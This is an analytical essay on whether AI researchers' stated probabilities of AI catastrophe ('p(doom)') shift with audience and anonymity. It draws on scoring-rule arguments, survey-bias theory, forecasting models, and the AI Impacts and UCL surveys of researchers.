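# Anonymous and Public Estimates of AI Catastrophe Risk: Does the Audience Change the Number?

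## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began around 2009 as shorthand on internet forums and spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Researchers and company heads now give such estimates in surveys, interviews and social media posts. People often rely on these numbers when arguing about how seriously to take the risk, and they usually assume that a person has one number and gives it to everyone who asks.

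Suppose a researcher at an AI company gives a p(doom) of 15% on an anonymous web form. The next week, the researcher tells a journalist 5% on the record. When a manager asks over lunch, shortly before a product launch, the researcher says "low single digits". At a weekend workshop on AI safety, where the last few speakers have all said more than 30%, the researcher says 25%. Whether real people's answers vary with the audience like this, in which direction and by how much, is an empirical question that is harder to answer than it seems.

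A person's private probability is the one they would give if nobody else could ever learn the answer. Their reported probability is the one they give in a survey, an interview or a public statement. An elicitation is any procedure for getting people to state their probabilities. In the invented case, all four numbers are reported probabilities, including the 15% on the web form. That 15% may be the closest to the private probability, but nobody can confirm this directly.

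Two reported estimates can also differ because the questions behind them differ. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans, adding "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Shendruk 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked an audience at Harvard a question that set no deadline, counted permanent disempowerment of humanity as well as extinction, and told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Someone could consistently answer 10% for extinction within a decade and 40% for the Harvard question, so a gap between the two numbers need not come from a difference in audience.

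### Who can link an answer to a person

Brandeis University's *Anonymous vs. Confidential*, a guide for people who run studies on human subjects, strictly separates two terms that mean roughly the same thing in everyday speech. An answer is anonymous if nobody, including the researcher, can link it to the person who gave it. It is confidential if the researcher can link it to that person but promises not to disclose it. By this standard a face-to-face survey is never anonymous, even if the interviewer doesn't write down any names.

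Web forms are not automatically anonymous either. The software may log the address of the respondent's computer, and answers to background questions can identify a person. In the guide's example, a study records the religion, sex, year and major of 400 students, and only one is a Christian female freshman in philosophy. A survey that asked AI researchers for their employer, seniority and specialty could likewise identify a member of a small team. A respondent who notices this halfway through the form may answer the rest as if their name were attached.

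A pseudonymous answer carries a code or an invented name in place of the real one. If somebody keeps the list that matches codes to names, the answer is confidential at best. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) likewise treat pseudonymised data as personal data under European law as long as anyone can link them to an individual. Users of forecasting websites often work under a handle, which builds up its own reputation. They may care about that reputation even if no reader ever learns their real name.

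An attributed answer appears in public with the name of the person who gave it, as Hubinger's did. The researcher's answer to the manager over lunch fits none of these labels well. Nobody publishes it, but the manager knows who gave it and has a say over the researcher's career.

### Forecasts that nobody scores in time

Forecasting has a standard remedy for dishonest numbers. A proper scoring rule is a formula that compares a forecast with what happened and gives the best expected score to a person who states what he or she believes. Under the Brier score, the best-known example, a forecaster who reports a probability r pays a penalty of (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not. Someone with a private probability p therefore expects a penalty of

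p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

which is smallest when r = p. A person who privately believes 20% expects to pay 0.16 for reporting 20% and 0.1825 for reporting 5%. The gap is small, but over many forecasts it adds up, and shading costs the forecaster something.

Extinction removes the first term, because nobody is left to collect the penalty if the event happens. The expected penalty is then just (1 − p)r², which is smallest at r = 0 whatever the forecaster believes. For the same person, the expected penalty is now 0.032 for reporting the honest 20% and 0.002 for reporting 5%. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a respondent who estimates a company's risk of bankruptcy and is paid at the end of the quarter, but only if the company survives. That respondent does best to report a risk of zero. Lehmann points out that a scoring rule still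 rewards honesty when there is only a small chance that anyone will apply it, because multiplying every penalty by the same constant doesn't change the best answer. With extinction, the chance of being scored depends on the outcome, so the rule favors estimates that are too low.

On Metaculus, a website where users forecast public questions for points, one user remarked that the best strategy on an extinction question was to enter the lowest possible probability, and labelled the comment "pseudo humorous". Participants in the discussion under *some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued over whether this mattered. One of them put the chance that Metaculus would still exist in 2100, and that a given user would be alive and still care about the points, at roughly one in 10,000. By that estimate, the points give hardly anyone a reason to enter either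 a number near zero or an honest one. According to another comment, the incentive to go low may have some force for shorter horizons.

An ordinary survey asks people for their estimates, a procedure Lehmann calls introspection, and does not score the answers. Respondents gain nothing from accuracy, so they have little reason to spend effort on it. A near deadline would not change much. Someone who said in 2026 that the chance of catastrophe by 2036 was 10% also thought survival was 90% likely, so survival would barely count against the forecast. Respondents therefore face no penalty for an inaccurate p(doom), while journalists, managers and colleagues who hear the number react at once.

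### How a probability differs from a vote

Survey researchers have studied such reactions since the middle of the last century. They usually call the result social desirability bias, a shift in answers towards what the respondent thinks an audience approves of. In the first American National Election Study, for example, 74% of the sample said that they had voted in 1952, when official turnout was 63%. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, warn that some of this gap may come from poor memory or from the kind of people who take part in surveys, though recent studies that match respondents to voting records find misreporting to be a major cause. With illicit drug use, the bias is towards underreporting. Blair and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 30–70% of clinically confirmed users underreported their use, a range that comes from Tourangeau and Yan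 (2007), *Sensitive questions in surveys*. Tourangeau and Yan describe misreporting as largely situational, because it depends on how the survey works and on whether the respondent has anything embarrassing to report. Krumpal, in *Determinants of social desirability bias in sensitive surveys*, describes a general pattern in which people overreport what others approve of and underreport what others disapprove of.

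Blair and colleagues prefer the wider term "sensitivity bias", because people also misreport out of fear of a fine, a lost job or violence. They argue that it occurs only if the respondent has an audience in mind, thinks this audience can work out the answer at least roughly and prefers a particular answer, and expects some bad consequence from not giving that answer. If any of these conditions is missing, a direct question may work well enough. At the manager's lunch table, all four plausibly hold. An anonymous form stops the manager from working out the answer, but this helps only if the researcher believes that the form is anonymous. Blair and colleagues also count the respondent as a possible audience, which anonymity doesn't remove. A person who takes pride in being a level-headed scientist may be uncomfortable typing 40% even when nobody else is watching.

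A validation study measures how many people misreport by checking survey answers against records or some other known truth. This is possible for voting and drug use because election offices keep lists of who voted and laboratories can test a sample. There is no such record of anyone's p(doom). If a researcher gives 15% on an anonymous form and 5% to a journalist, we cannot check which number is closer to what the researcher believes. Even a catastrophe would not settle the question, because it would be evidence about the quality of the forecast but not about whether the forecaster believed it.

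A deeper difference is that someone asked whether they voted has one true answer and usually knows it. Blair and colleagues assume that every respondent has one true value, which the spoken answer may or may not match, and they say this assumption fails where people hold no specific belief or where there are "multiple truths". Both problems can arise with probabilities of extinction. In 2024 the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton gave more than 50% as his independent impression and 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account. Both numbers can be sincere, and an interviewer who asks only for "your p(doom)" may get either.

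Other people may have no number until someone asks. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which presented a 2022 tournament on long-run dangers, pointed to an accompanying survey of the public. Estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when respondents gave odds, in the form "1 in so many", than when they gave percentages. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, replied that the experts in the tournament mostly had considered views already and were probably less affected. The commenter answered that even an effect a thousand times smaller would completely change the picture. It is unclear how far the result applies to AI researchers. Those who have argued about the risk for years surely have firmer numbers than a member of the public, but Shendruk's description of p(doom) as "a hunch with a percent sign"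 may be about right for some respondents.

For people who have no settled estimate, a journalist's presence would help produce a number rather than conceal one. They still have a private probability in a thin sense, as the number they would have written if nobody would ever know, but it isn't a stored figure that the right technique could bring out. We can still ask whether the audience changes the number, but it may not make sense to ask which number is the true one.

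### Pressure in either direction

Nearly everyone knows the approved answer to "Did you vote?" For p(doom) the approved answer depends on the company.

Some of the pressure is to give low numbers that sound sober. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", though Coxon heard the same people express fear. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post, which is one person's account of unnamed colleagues and concerns their phrasing more than their percentages. But it describes the same pressure that the invented researcher felt in front of the journalist.

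People who work on the risk may instead feel pressure to give higher numbers, since others could ask why they built a career on a problem they consider very unlikely. Psychologists use the term audience tuning for adjusting a message to the known views of the person or group receiving it, which could easily occur at a safety workshop. The Harvard poll was taken in a similar setting. Kestin and Soares polled attendees before and after a talk in which Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that advanced AI threatens extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose by about six percentage points. Kestin and Soares interpret the rise mainly as a change of belief, but they acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to give higher numbers, which anonymous polling reduces but does not remove. The poll had no comparison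 group answering under other conditions, so it cannot show how much of the rise came from persuasion and how much from social pressure.

Critics of the industry suspect a commercial motive for high public numbers. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) describes the versions of this claim: talk of danger advertises a powerful product, draws attention away from present harms, or invites regulation that would shut out smaller rivals. Alexander rejects them all, partly because experts outside the companies are just as worried and partly because the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. The timing of those warnings is good evidence against a scheme to lift share prices. It is weaker evidence against ordinary social pressure, which requires no scheme and could have come from the leaders' friends at the time.

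Because the pressures oppose each other, they can cancel in an average. If half of a group lowers its estimates by ten percentage points in public and the other half raises its estimates by ten, the group's mean stays the same even though every member has changed their number.

### What each kind of evidence could show

The cleanest test would randomly split AI researchers into two halves, ask one half for their estimates anonymously and the other half by name, and compare the answers. Nobody appears to have run this test. The existing evidence usually either comes from AI researchers or compares anonymous with named answers, but not both.

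Surveys and public statements both cover the right people, AI researchers. Surveys can show how a large group answers anonymously, and public statements can show what individuals say under their own names. A gap between the two could come from the audience, but it could equally be a selection effect, a difference that arises because the two sets contain different people. Researchers with striking opinions are more likely to be quoted in public, because they and journalists seek each other out. Surveys have their own selection effect, non-response bias, which arises when the people who decline to answer differ from those who respond. Comparing the same person's answers in a survey and an interview would remove the selection problem, provided that the questions were similar and the dates were close.

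In controlled experiments, psychologists randomly assign some participants to justify their answers to an audience, so any difference between the groups must come from that requirement or from chance. But the participants are rarely experts, and the questions are rarely about extinction. In economics and medicine, professionals forecast both with and without their names attached, and the outcomes are soon known, so researchers can see whether attaching a name changes a forecast's accuracy as well as its size.

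Estimates made in groups can also be affected by herding, which means moving one's estimate towards those that others have already given. Herding can occur whether or not the estimates carry names. In a Delphi procedure, experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise over several rounds. Because the procedure combines anonymity with feedback, comparing a Delphi panel with an open meeting cannot by itself show which of the two caused a difference in the estimates.

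The closest thing to a measurement of lying comes from survey research, which uses validation studies and techniques that hide individual answers. In randomized response, a chance device hides what any one answer means, but researchers can still compute the group's rate. For example, each respondent might toss a coin in private, say "yes" on heads whatever the truth, and answer honestly on tails. If 60% say "yes", about 50% did so because of the coin. The other 10% come from the half who got tails, which implies a true rate of about 20%. In a list experiment, respondents say only how many statements on a list they agree with, and half of them see an extra, sensitive statement. Blair and colleagues describe a Kenyan survey in which everybody heard the same four campaign experiences and some also heard a fifth, receiving money from a party or politician. The difference between the two groups'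 average counts estimates the share who took money, though almost no individual has admitted to it. In these forms, both techniques work only for yes-or-no questions. To use them on p(doom), a researcher would have to turn the probability into a statement such as "I think the chance is above 10%", and would learn how many people agree but not anyone's actual estimate.

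## Why a reported probability may differ from the one a person holds

Someone who gives a p(doom) in front of other people may want to say what they believe and also to please whoever is listening. A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows how the two wishes could combine into one number. Let p be the person's private probability, a the number the audience favors and r the number the person reports. Suppose the person chooses r to minimize

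s(r − p)² + w(r − a)²

The first term is the cost of departing from p. Its weight, s, is large if a scoring rule punishes inaccuracy or if the person simply dislikes saying something untrue. The second term is the cost of disappointing the audience, and w is the weight on approval. At the minimum the derivative with respect to r is zero, so 2s(r − p) + 2w(r − a) = 0, which gives

r = (sp + wa) / (s + w)

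The reported probability is a weighted average of p, the probability the person holds, and a, the probability the audience favors, with weights s and w respectively. Suppose a researcher with p = 30% and w = 1 faces an audience that favors 5%. If s = 1, the researcher reports 17.5%. If s = 0.2, the researcher reports about 9%. If the audience instead favors 50% and s = 1, the researcher reports 40%.

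The shift away from the private probability, r − p, equals w(a − p)/(s + w), so it grows with the distance between the person's estimate and the audience's. A shared audience therefore brings people's answers closer together. With s = w and a = 5%, two people who privately hold 10% and 50% report 7.5% and 27.5%, which halves their disagreement. For given values of a and p, the shift depends only on the ratio of w to s. Since nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time to reward accuracy, s has to come from honesty or professional pride, and where these are weak, even a mild wish for approval could change the reported probability a lot.

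The squared terms simplify the algebra, but they also build in the assumption that people barely mind small departures from p. Everyone in the model therefore reports a number at least slightly different from p. A person who regards any false number as a lie would instead report p exactly or refuse to answer.

*How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?* (Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren, 2012) analyzes the same kind of trade-off in a social network. Each person has a fixed internal opinion and expresses a weighted average of it and what their neighbors express. The neighbors are compromising too, so the favored number is no longer fixed. In one example, three people stand in a row with internal opinions of 0, ½ and 1, and each listens only to those next to them. They settle on expressing ¼, ½ and ¾. If these were probabilities of catastrophe, the group's average would still be 50%, but the group would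 look much more moderate than it is. In another example, everyone has an internal opinion of 0 and listens only to a celebrity, who has an opinion of 1 and listens to nobody. Each follower then expresses ½. A famous researcher with a well-known p(doom) could similarly affect the numbers that admirers give. But the equation is the same whether the followers are pretending or have sincerely taken the celebrity's view into account.

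### Forecasters who want to look well informed

An audience can distort forecasts even if it only wants accurate ones. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, compare two theories of how this happens. In the first, which they call reputational cheap talk, an audience compares each forecast with the outcome to judge how good the forecaster's information was. In a later chapter, *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2012) explain why honesty is not the best way to impress such an audience.

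A forecaster can look better informed by reporting a number closer to the consensus than the one they hold. Suppose the public expects the economy to grow by 2%. A forecaster has private information that points to 4% and considers it exactly as reliable as the public expectation, so their honest forecast is 3%. If they report 3%, an audience that assumes honesty can infer that the private information pointed to 4%. But the forecaster expects growth to be 3%, which would make that information look wrong by one percentage point. If they report 2.5% instead, the audience infers that the private information pointed to 3%, which matches the growth the forecaster expects.

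This works only while the audience takes forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that once the audience expects shading, forecasts become imprecise but are no longer shaded. Forecasters can credibly convey the direction of their information but not its strength. A listener who understood the incentives might therefore believe a researcher who says the risk is above the usual estimate, but give little weight to the exact figure.

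Forecasters are less likely to conform in this way when they expect the outcome to be observed. Marinovic and colleagues note that if nobody could ever observe the outcome and forecasters cared only about reputation, they would always repeat the public expectation, because any other number might expose errors in their own information. Extinction comes close to this case. The median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Kestin and Soares compare with their Harvard poll. A researcher who cared only about looking competent might now say 5% regardless of what they believed.

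In Ottaviani and Sørensen's second theory, forecasters compete for a prize that goes to the most accurate, or is split among those who tie. A forecaster who moves a little away from the consensus is slightly less likely to win but would share the prize with fewer people, so forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate. There is no such prize for p(doom), but journalists and podcast hosts give attention immediately, and someone who states an unusual number may get an invitation they wouldn't get for saying 5%. The parallel is loose, because attention doesn't depend on being right.

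When forecasters want both a good reputation and the prize, they report honestly only if the two motives happen to cancel exactly. Marinovic and colleagues add that forecasters who know their information is good have a further reason to make extreme forecasts, which signal confidence. Older forecasters may therefore exaggerate, while younger ones, who are less sure of their ability, stay close to the consensus. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani confirmed one part of the reputational theory in a laboratory test, described in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, where people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain.

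Exaggeration does not necessarily make a group's average forecast less accurate. Honest forecasts all rely on the same public information, so their average gives it too much weight. *Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) models forecasters who want to stand out and therefore put extra weight on their private information, whose errors largely cancel across the group. The average of their reported forecasts is then more accurate than the average of their true beliefs, although each individual forecast is less accurate.

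Some audiences openly prefer forecasts that err in one direction. Marinovic and colleagues cite evidence that stock analysts with a record of optimism had more successful careers, even after accounting for accuracy. They extend their model to such audiences and find that the bias grows with the reward for it and shrinks as public information gets more precise. Public information about the chance of extinction is very imprecise, so it would do little to limit an employer's or a funder's influence.

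### Whose approval is at stake

The economic models mostly treat the audience as a single market, but in practice a researcher answers to particular people. In the social reference theory of Blair and colleagues, an answer depends on whom respondents have in mind, whether they think that group can learn the answer, which answer they think it prefers and what harm they expect from giving another. Since these are all matters of belief, an employee who wrongly thinks the boss will see a survey form may shade the answer just as much as one whose boss really will.

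For an employee of an AI company, the obvious reference group is the employer. The company will certainly learn what an employee tells a newspaper by name, and may or may not be able to identify a survey response. It is less clear which answer the company prefers. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, so at least some people there can make alarming statements. Coxon gave up equity to leave, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, and *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) puts the resignation two months before the stock options would have vested. Coxon lost the equity by resigning, not by stating a probability, but an employee who fears that a high number could lead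 to dismissal may have a similar amount to lose.

An academic's audience is more scattered and includes colleagues, students and grant reviewers. These people may read a quotation in the press but will probably never see a survey form. The academic may also not know which number they would prefer, because one department can contain both people who dismiss the risk and people who work on it, and then there is no clear direction in which to shade the estimate. The penalty for an unwelcome number is usually embarrassment, and tenure protects against much worse. A doctoral student whose supervisor finds talk of extinction silly is more vulnerable.

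Safety researchers often deal with groups that want different numbers. Colleagues and funders may expect a high one, while a government official who hears 60% may conclude that the speaker is a crank. The same person could therefore overstate their estimate at a workshop and understate it at a ministry. Blair and colleagues consider the harm an answer could do to other people as well as to the respondent, so a researcher might also lower a public estimate to keep the whole field from looking extreme.

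These differences affect comparisons between groups. If two groups shade their estimates by the same amount, the gap between them is still correct. But suppose a company employee and a safety researcher both privately hold 20%, with s = w, and their audiences favor 5% and 50%. They report 12.5% and 35%, and so appear to disagree strongly.

Blair and colleagues developed their theory mainly for yes-or-no questions, where they find biases typically under ten percentage points. That figure is the net share of people whose answers change, so it doesn't show how far one person's p(doom) would move.

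### Numbers made up on the spot and answers withheld

A researcher who says 15% on a form and 5% to a journalist may not have deliberately adjusted either number. Blair and colleagues allow for unconscious misreporting, in which a person has a true value but doesn't notice that their answer departs from it. If the researcher had no settled estimate, however, there was no true value to misreport, and the formula for r has no fixed p.

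Researchers could tell these cases apart by asking the same person the same question anonymously on two occasions. If the two answers differ as much as an anonymous answer differs from a named one, the gap between anonymous and named answers is poor evidence of shading. A made-up number should also vary with details unrelated to approval, such as whether the form lets people enter any number or offers ranges.

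Such details make comparisons between surveys unreliable. Before the Harvard talk, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the 5% from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. According to Kestin and Soares, the likely causes are that the audience had chosen to attend, the question was worded differently, the answers came in ranges, and AI had advanced considerably in the more than two years between the surveys. These causes could produce a large gap even if everyone answered honestly.

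People can also keep their number to themselves. In social reference theory, the reference group may prefer silence, as when a company would rather its staff gave no p(doom). On a taboo subject, giving any answer may be sensitive.

People who decline to answer can distort an average as much as people who shade their answers. If five of ten employees privately hold 5% and the other five hold 30%, their true average is 17.5%. If four of the more worried employees decline to speak publicly, the average of the remaining six is about 9%, even though all six answered honestly. An anonymous survey that persuaded the other four to take part would bring the average back to 17.5% without changing anybody's answer.

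### What should change when the names come off

Each mechanism implies a different pattern when the same group answers without names.

| Mechanism | Each person's answer | The group's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shading towards the audience's number | Moves back towards the private probability, most for people far from the favored number | The average moves away from the favored number, unless people had audiences with opposite wishes |
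| Conforming to protect a reputation | Moves away from the consensus | The spread widens |
| Exaggerating to stand out | Moves towards the consensus | The spread narrows |
| Making up a number on the spot | Changes about as much as between two named answers | The average shows no consistent shift |
| Declining to answer publicly | Stays the same for anyone who answers both times | More people answer, and the average moves towards the views of those who had been silent |

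Shading an estimate toward what the audience favors is hard to tell apart from conforming to the consensus when the audience favors the consensus too. The two can be told apart at a safety workshop where the audience favors a number well above the usual estimate. An average can also shift either because people shade their answers or because some stay silent, so it helps to follow individuals.

The predictions for shading assume that anonymity eliminates the wish for approval, but anonymous respondents still want to approve of their own answers. Suppose that anonymity only lowers w from 1 to 0.25 for the researcher with a private estimate of 30%. With s = 1 and a = 5%, the reported estimate rises from 17.5% to 25%, which is still below the private one.

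Anonymity may also weaken the motive for accuracy. Marinovic and colleagues quote Croushore's 1993 account of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia conducts without publishing names. Croushore expected anonymity to free economists from pressure to conform, but noted that they could no longer claim credit for good forecasts or be held accountable for bad ones. In the simple model, s then falls along with w. If both fall by half, the researcher still reports 17.5%.

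Finally, people may repeat in an anonymous survey what they have already said publicly. Industry experts told Marinovic and colleagues that forecasters often seem to submit their public forecasts to anonymous surveys. Preparing a second number takes effort, and the survey's editor might notice that it differs from the public one. Gemmi and Valchev present direct evidence of this habit in the Philadelphia survey, and conclude that the incentives that shape public forecasts also affect the anonymous ones. An AI researcher who said 10% on a podcast may likewise enter 10% in an anonymous survey, so matching answers don't prove that the public one was honest.

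## What AI researchers answer in anonymous and confidential surveys

The most widely reported estimates that AI researchers have given without their names attached come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research organization AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts does not appear to have published the 2024 results, which Grace describes as "coming soon" in its *FAQ*, a defense of the survey's methods. The latest available results are therefore from 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) analyzes them together with the 2022 results.

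In October 2023 the team emailed everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in the field's top journal. Of the 20,066 email addresses they collected, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people (15% of the working addresses) answered at least one question. The 2022 survey covered only two of the conferences and got responses from 738 people (17%).

### A promise of confidentiality

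In the 2023 invitation, the team told recipients that it would anonymize the results. The answers were confidential rather than anonymous by the Brandeis guide's definitions, because the team could link them to people. The team emailed each researcher a private link. To check whether respondents were typical of the field, it looked up the gender, region, citation count and employer type for 369 of them, and tested whether these details correlated with their answers about advanced AI. It also paid respondents $50 through an outside company. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the choice of reward depended on the country where the respondent's computer appeared to be.

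In its survey form, AI Impacts (2022) promised to keep responses anonymous in the published summary and dataset. But it also told respondents that Grace would control the data, that colleagues and contractors might have access to it, and that public authorities could obtain it through a lawful order.

Someone who read this promise could reasonably expect their employer never to see the form. In Blair and colleagues' terms, the promise removes one audience but leaves another, the survey team. Grace acknowledges that the affiliations on the invitation connect the team with the AI safety community. A respondent who wanted to please the survey team would have had a reason to give a higher risk estimate.

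Hundreds of respondents also let the team thank them by name in an early version of the paper. The list doesn't show their answers, but the team published the anonymized dataset too, so someone trying to match answers to people could start from those names.

### How much the wording matters

Everyone in the 2023 survey gave a probability that the long-run impact of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person also saw one of three further questions, chosen at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause they named or in whether they set a deadline.

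| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" causing it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run impact | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

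Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second probability in the table should not be higher than the first, but its median is twice as high. Respondents were randomly assigned to one version of the question, so the two groups should have been alike, and the difference probably comes from the wording or from luck. Someone who found a gap of this size between a survey and interviews could easily mistake it for an effect of social pressure.

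The two groups' answers are also closer than their medians. In the first group 47% of people gave 10% or more, and in the second 51% did. Most people answer in round numbers, so this difference of four percentage points was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. But if everyone in the first group who gave 10% or more had halved their answer, the median would still have been 5%, while the mean would have fallen from 16.2% to between 8% and 11%. Comparing only the medians of anonymous and public estimates could therefore miss much of how people adjust their answers for an audience.

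The successive waves offer weak evidence that disapproval was not keeping the estimates down. Müller and Bostrom (2016), who surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, noted that some people ignored the risks of superintelligent AI or considered them science fiction. By October 2023 ChatGPT was almost a year old and two widely signed letters had warned about AI, which presumably made it easier to give a high number. But the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the mean fell from 14% to 9% between the last two waves. If stigma had been suppressing the earlier estimates, we might have expected a rise. Opinions could have changed for other reasons at the same time, though, and the stigma had not disappeared. In 2023, 55% of those asked attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost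 entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

### The 85% who did not reply

About 1,560 respondents to the 2023 survey gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. They were 58% of those who answered the question, but only 8.5% of the researchers with working email addresses. The survey does not establish whether most AI researchers would give a probability that high, because most of those contacted did not answer the question.

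AI Impacts tried to keep researchers' opinions from influencing who took part. Its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The survey took about 16 minutes. Offering $50 substantially raised the response rate in a pilot, so the team extended the offer to everyone. They also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders.

Few people left partway through, whether from dislike of the questions or for another reason. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Grace calculates in the FAQ that even if the people who dropped out or skipped the extinction question were all the least worried, the true median would be the observed 45th percentile, which is also 5%. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered no questions. They could see at most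 the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

Grace's best argument against selection bias concerns respondents who had thought little about the topic. The survey asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who said "very little" or "a little", meaning the subject had come up in a few conversations at most, had a median extinction estimate of 5%, the same as the whole sample. Those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal had a median of 9%. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs, so an influx of worried enthusiasts cannot explain the 5%.

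However, this defense has a drawback. People who can't remember ever thinking about smarter-than-human machines probably came up with a number while filling in the form, so we can learn little from their answers about what researchers hold back in public.

The team also compared respondents with a sample of 589 people who had not replied. People who worked in industry, who probably had the most to fear from an employer, were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Industry researchers who did reply had a median extinction estimate of 5%, the same as academics, which is some evidence against strong pressure from companies. But a researcher who didn't trust the promise of confidentiality could have deleted the email. Researchers in Asia were slightly less likely to respond, and people who took their first degree there gave a higher median estimate, 10%, so this imbalance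 would have lowered the overall estimate.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell, who was invited to take the survey but did not respond, suggests that the kind of people who respond may skew the results. The survey also left out AI ethics conferences, whose authors might have had other priorities. The team found that authors with more than 1,000 citations took part at 69% of the usual rate. Those who took part answered much like everyone else, and 59% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

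Some people decline these surveys because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts offered a link where people who declined could explain why. Only 12 people used it, and two of them objected to the consequences they expected from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI down and attention to long-term risks at the expense of present problems. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to estimate how common this is. Grace tried different logos and affiliations on the 2022 invitations and noticed no systematic effect on response rates, but describes this as a practical effort to get more replies rather than a careful experiment.

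A 2019 survey cited by Grace and colleagues, however, produced a lower estimate with a higher response rate. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers from two of the same conferences about the long-run impact of advanced AI. About 20% responded, and their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. We would expect this difference if worried researchers were more likely to answer Grace's invitations. But Grace's own 2016 survey also had a somewhat higher response rate than the 2023 one, and its median was 5%. Non-response may well have changed the average a little, but its effect would have to be very large to turn a true median near zero into 5%, and the evidence from people with little interest in the topic makes that unlikely.

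### A survey that asked about worries

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticize Grace's questions more than the sample. They argue that asking researchers for a probability of extinction treats them as people with special knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. O'Donovan and colleagues ran their own survey at University College London (UCL) in the summer of 2024. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) first reported it.

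O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had recently posted papers on AI to a public archive, and offered no payment. 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 completed it. The team analyzed 4,260 completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form. The 7.6% response rate they report counts everyone who started, but they analyzed answers from only about 4.3% of those invited. Grace's 15% counts anyone who answered at least one question, so it isn't quite comparable with either figure. O'Donovan and colleagues mention the consent form but don't describe what it promised about privacy or say whether they could match answers to email addresses.

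The survey included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted 3,718 replies into categories and found existential risk in 3.4% of them and alignment or control in 4.0%. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. On a separate question, 87% of respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks. In Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a member of the team answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not".

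The UCL survey shows that few researchers think of extinction first when nobody has mentioned it, but it doesn't show what probability they would give it. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, and is nearly certain that it will spread misinformation, could easily name misinformation as their greatest worry. Respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues had much the same priorities as UCL's. Asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information, more than for any other scenario. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh when Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern.

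*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 77% of the AI experts it surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Because the two figures add up to 120%, at least about a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements, so either figure alone would be a misleading summary of their views.

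O'Donovan and colleagues also found small differences between researchers with different types of employer. Those in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. About 2% of those at universities and research organizations named environmental harm as their main worry, compared with roughly none of those in companies. Company researchers may have avoided criticizing their employer's business, but people who worry about energy use may also be less inclined to join an AI company. The team accepts that people interested in the subject were probably more likely to respond. Because respondents were not paid, as they were in Grace's survey, that interest would have had more influence on who took part.

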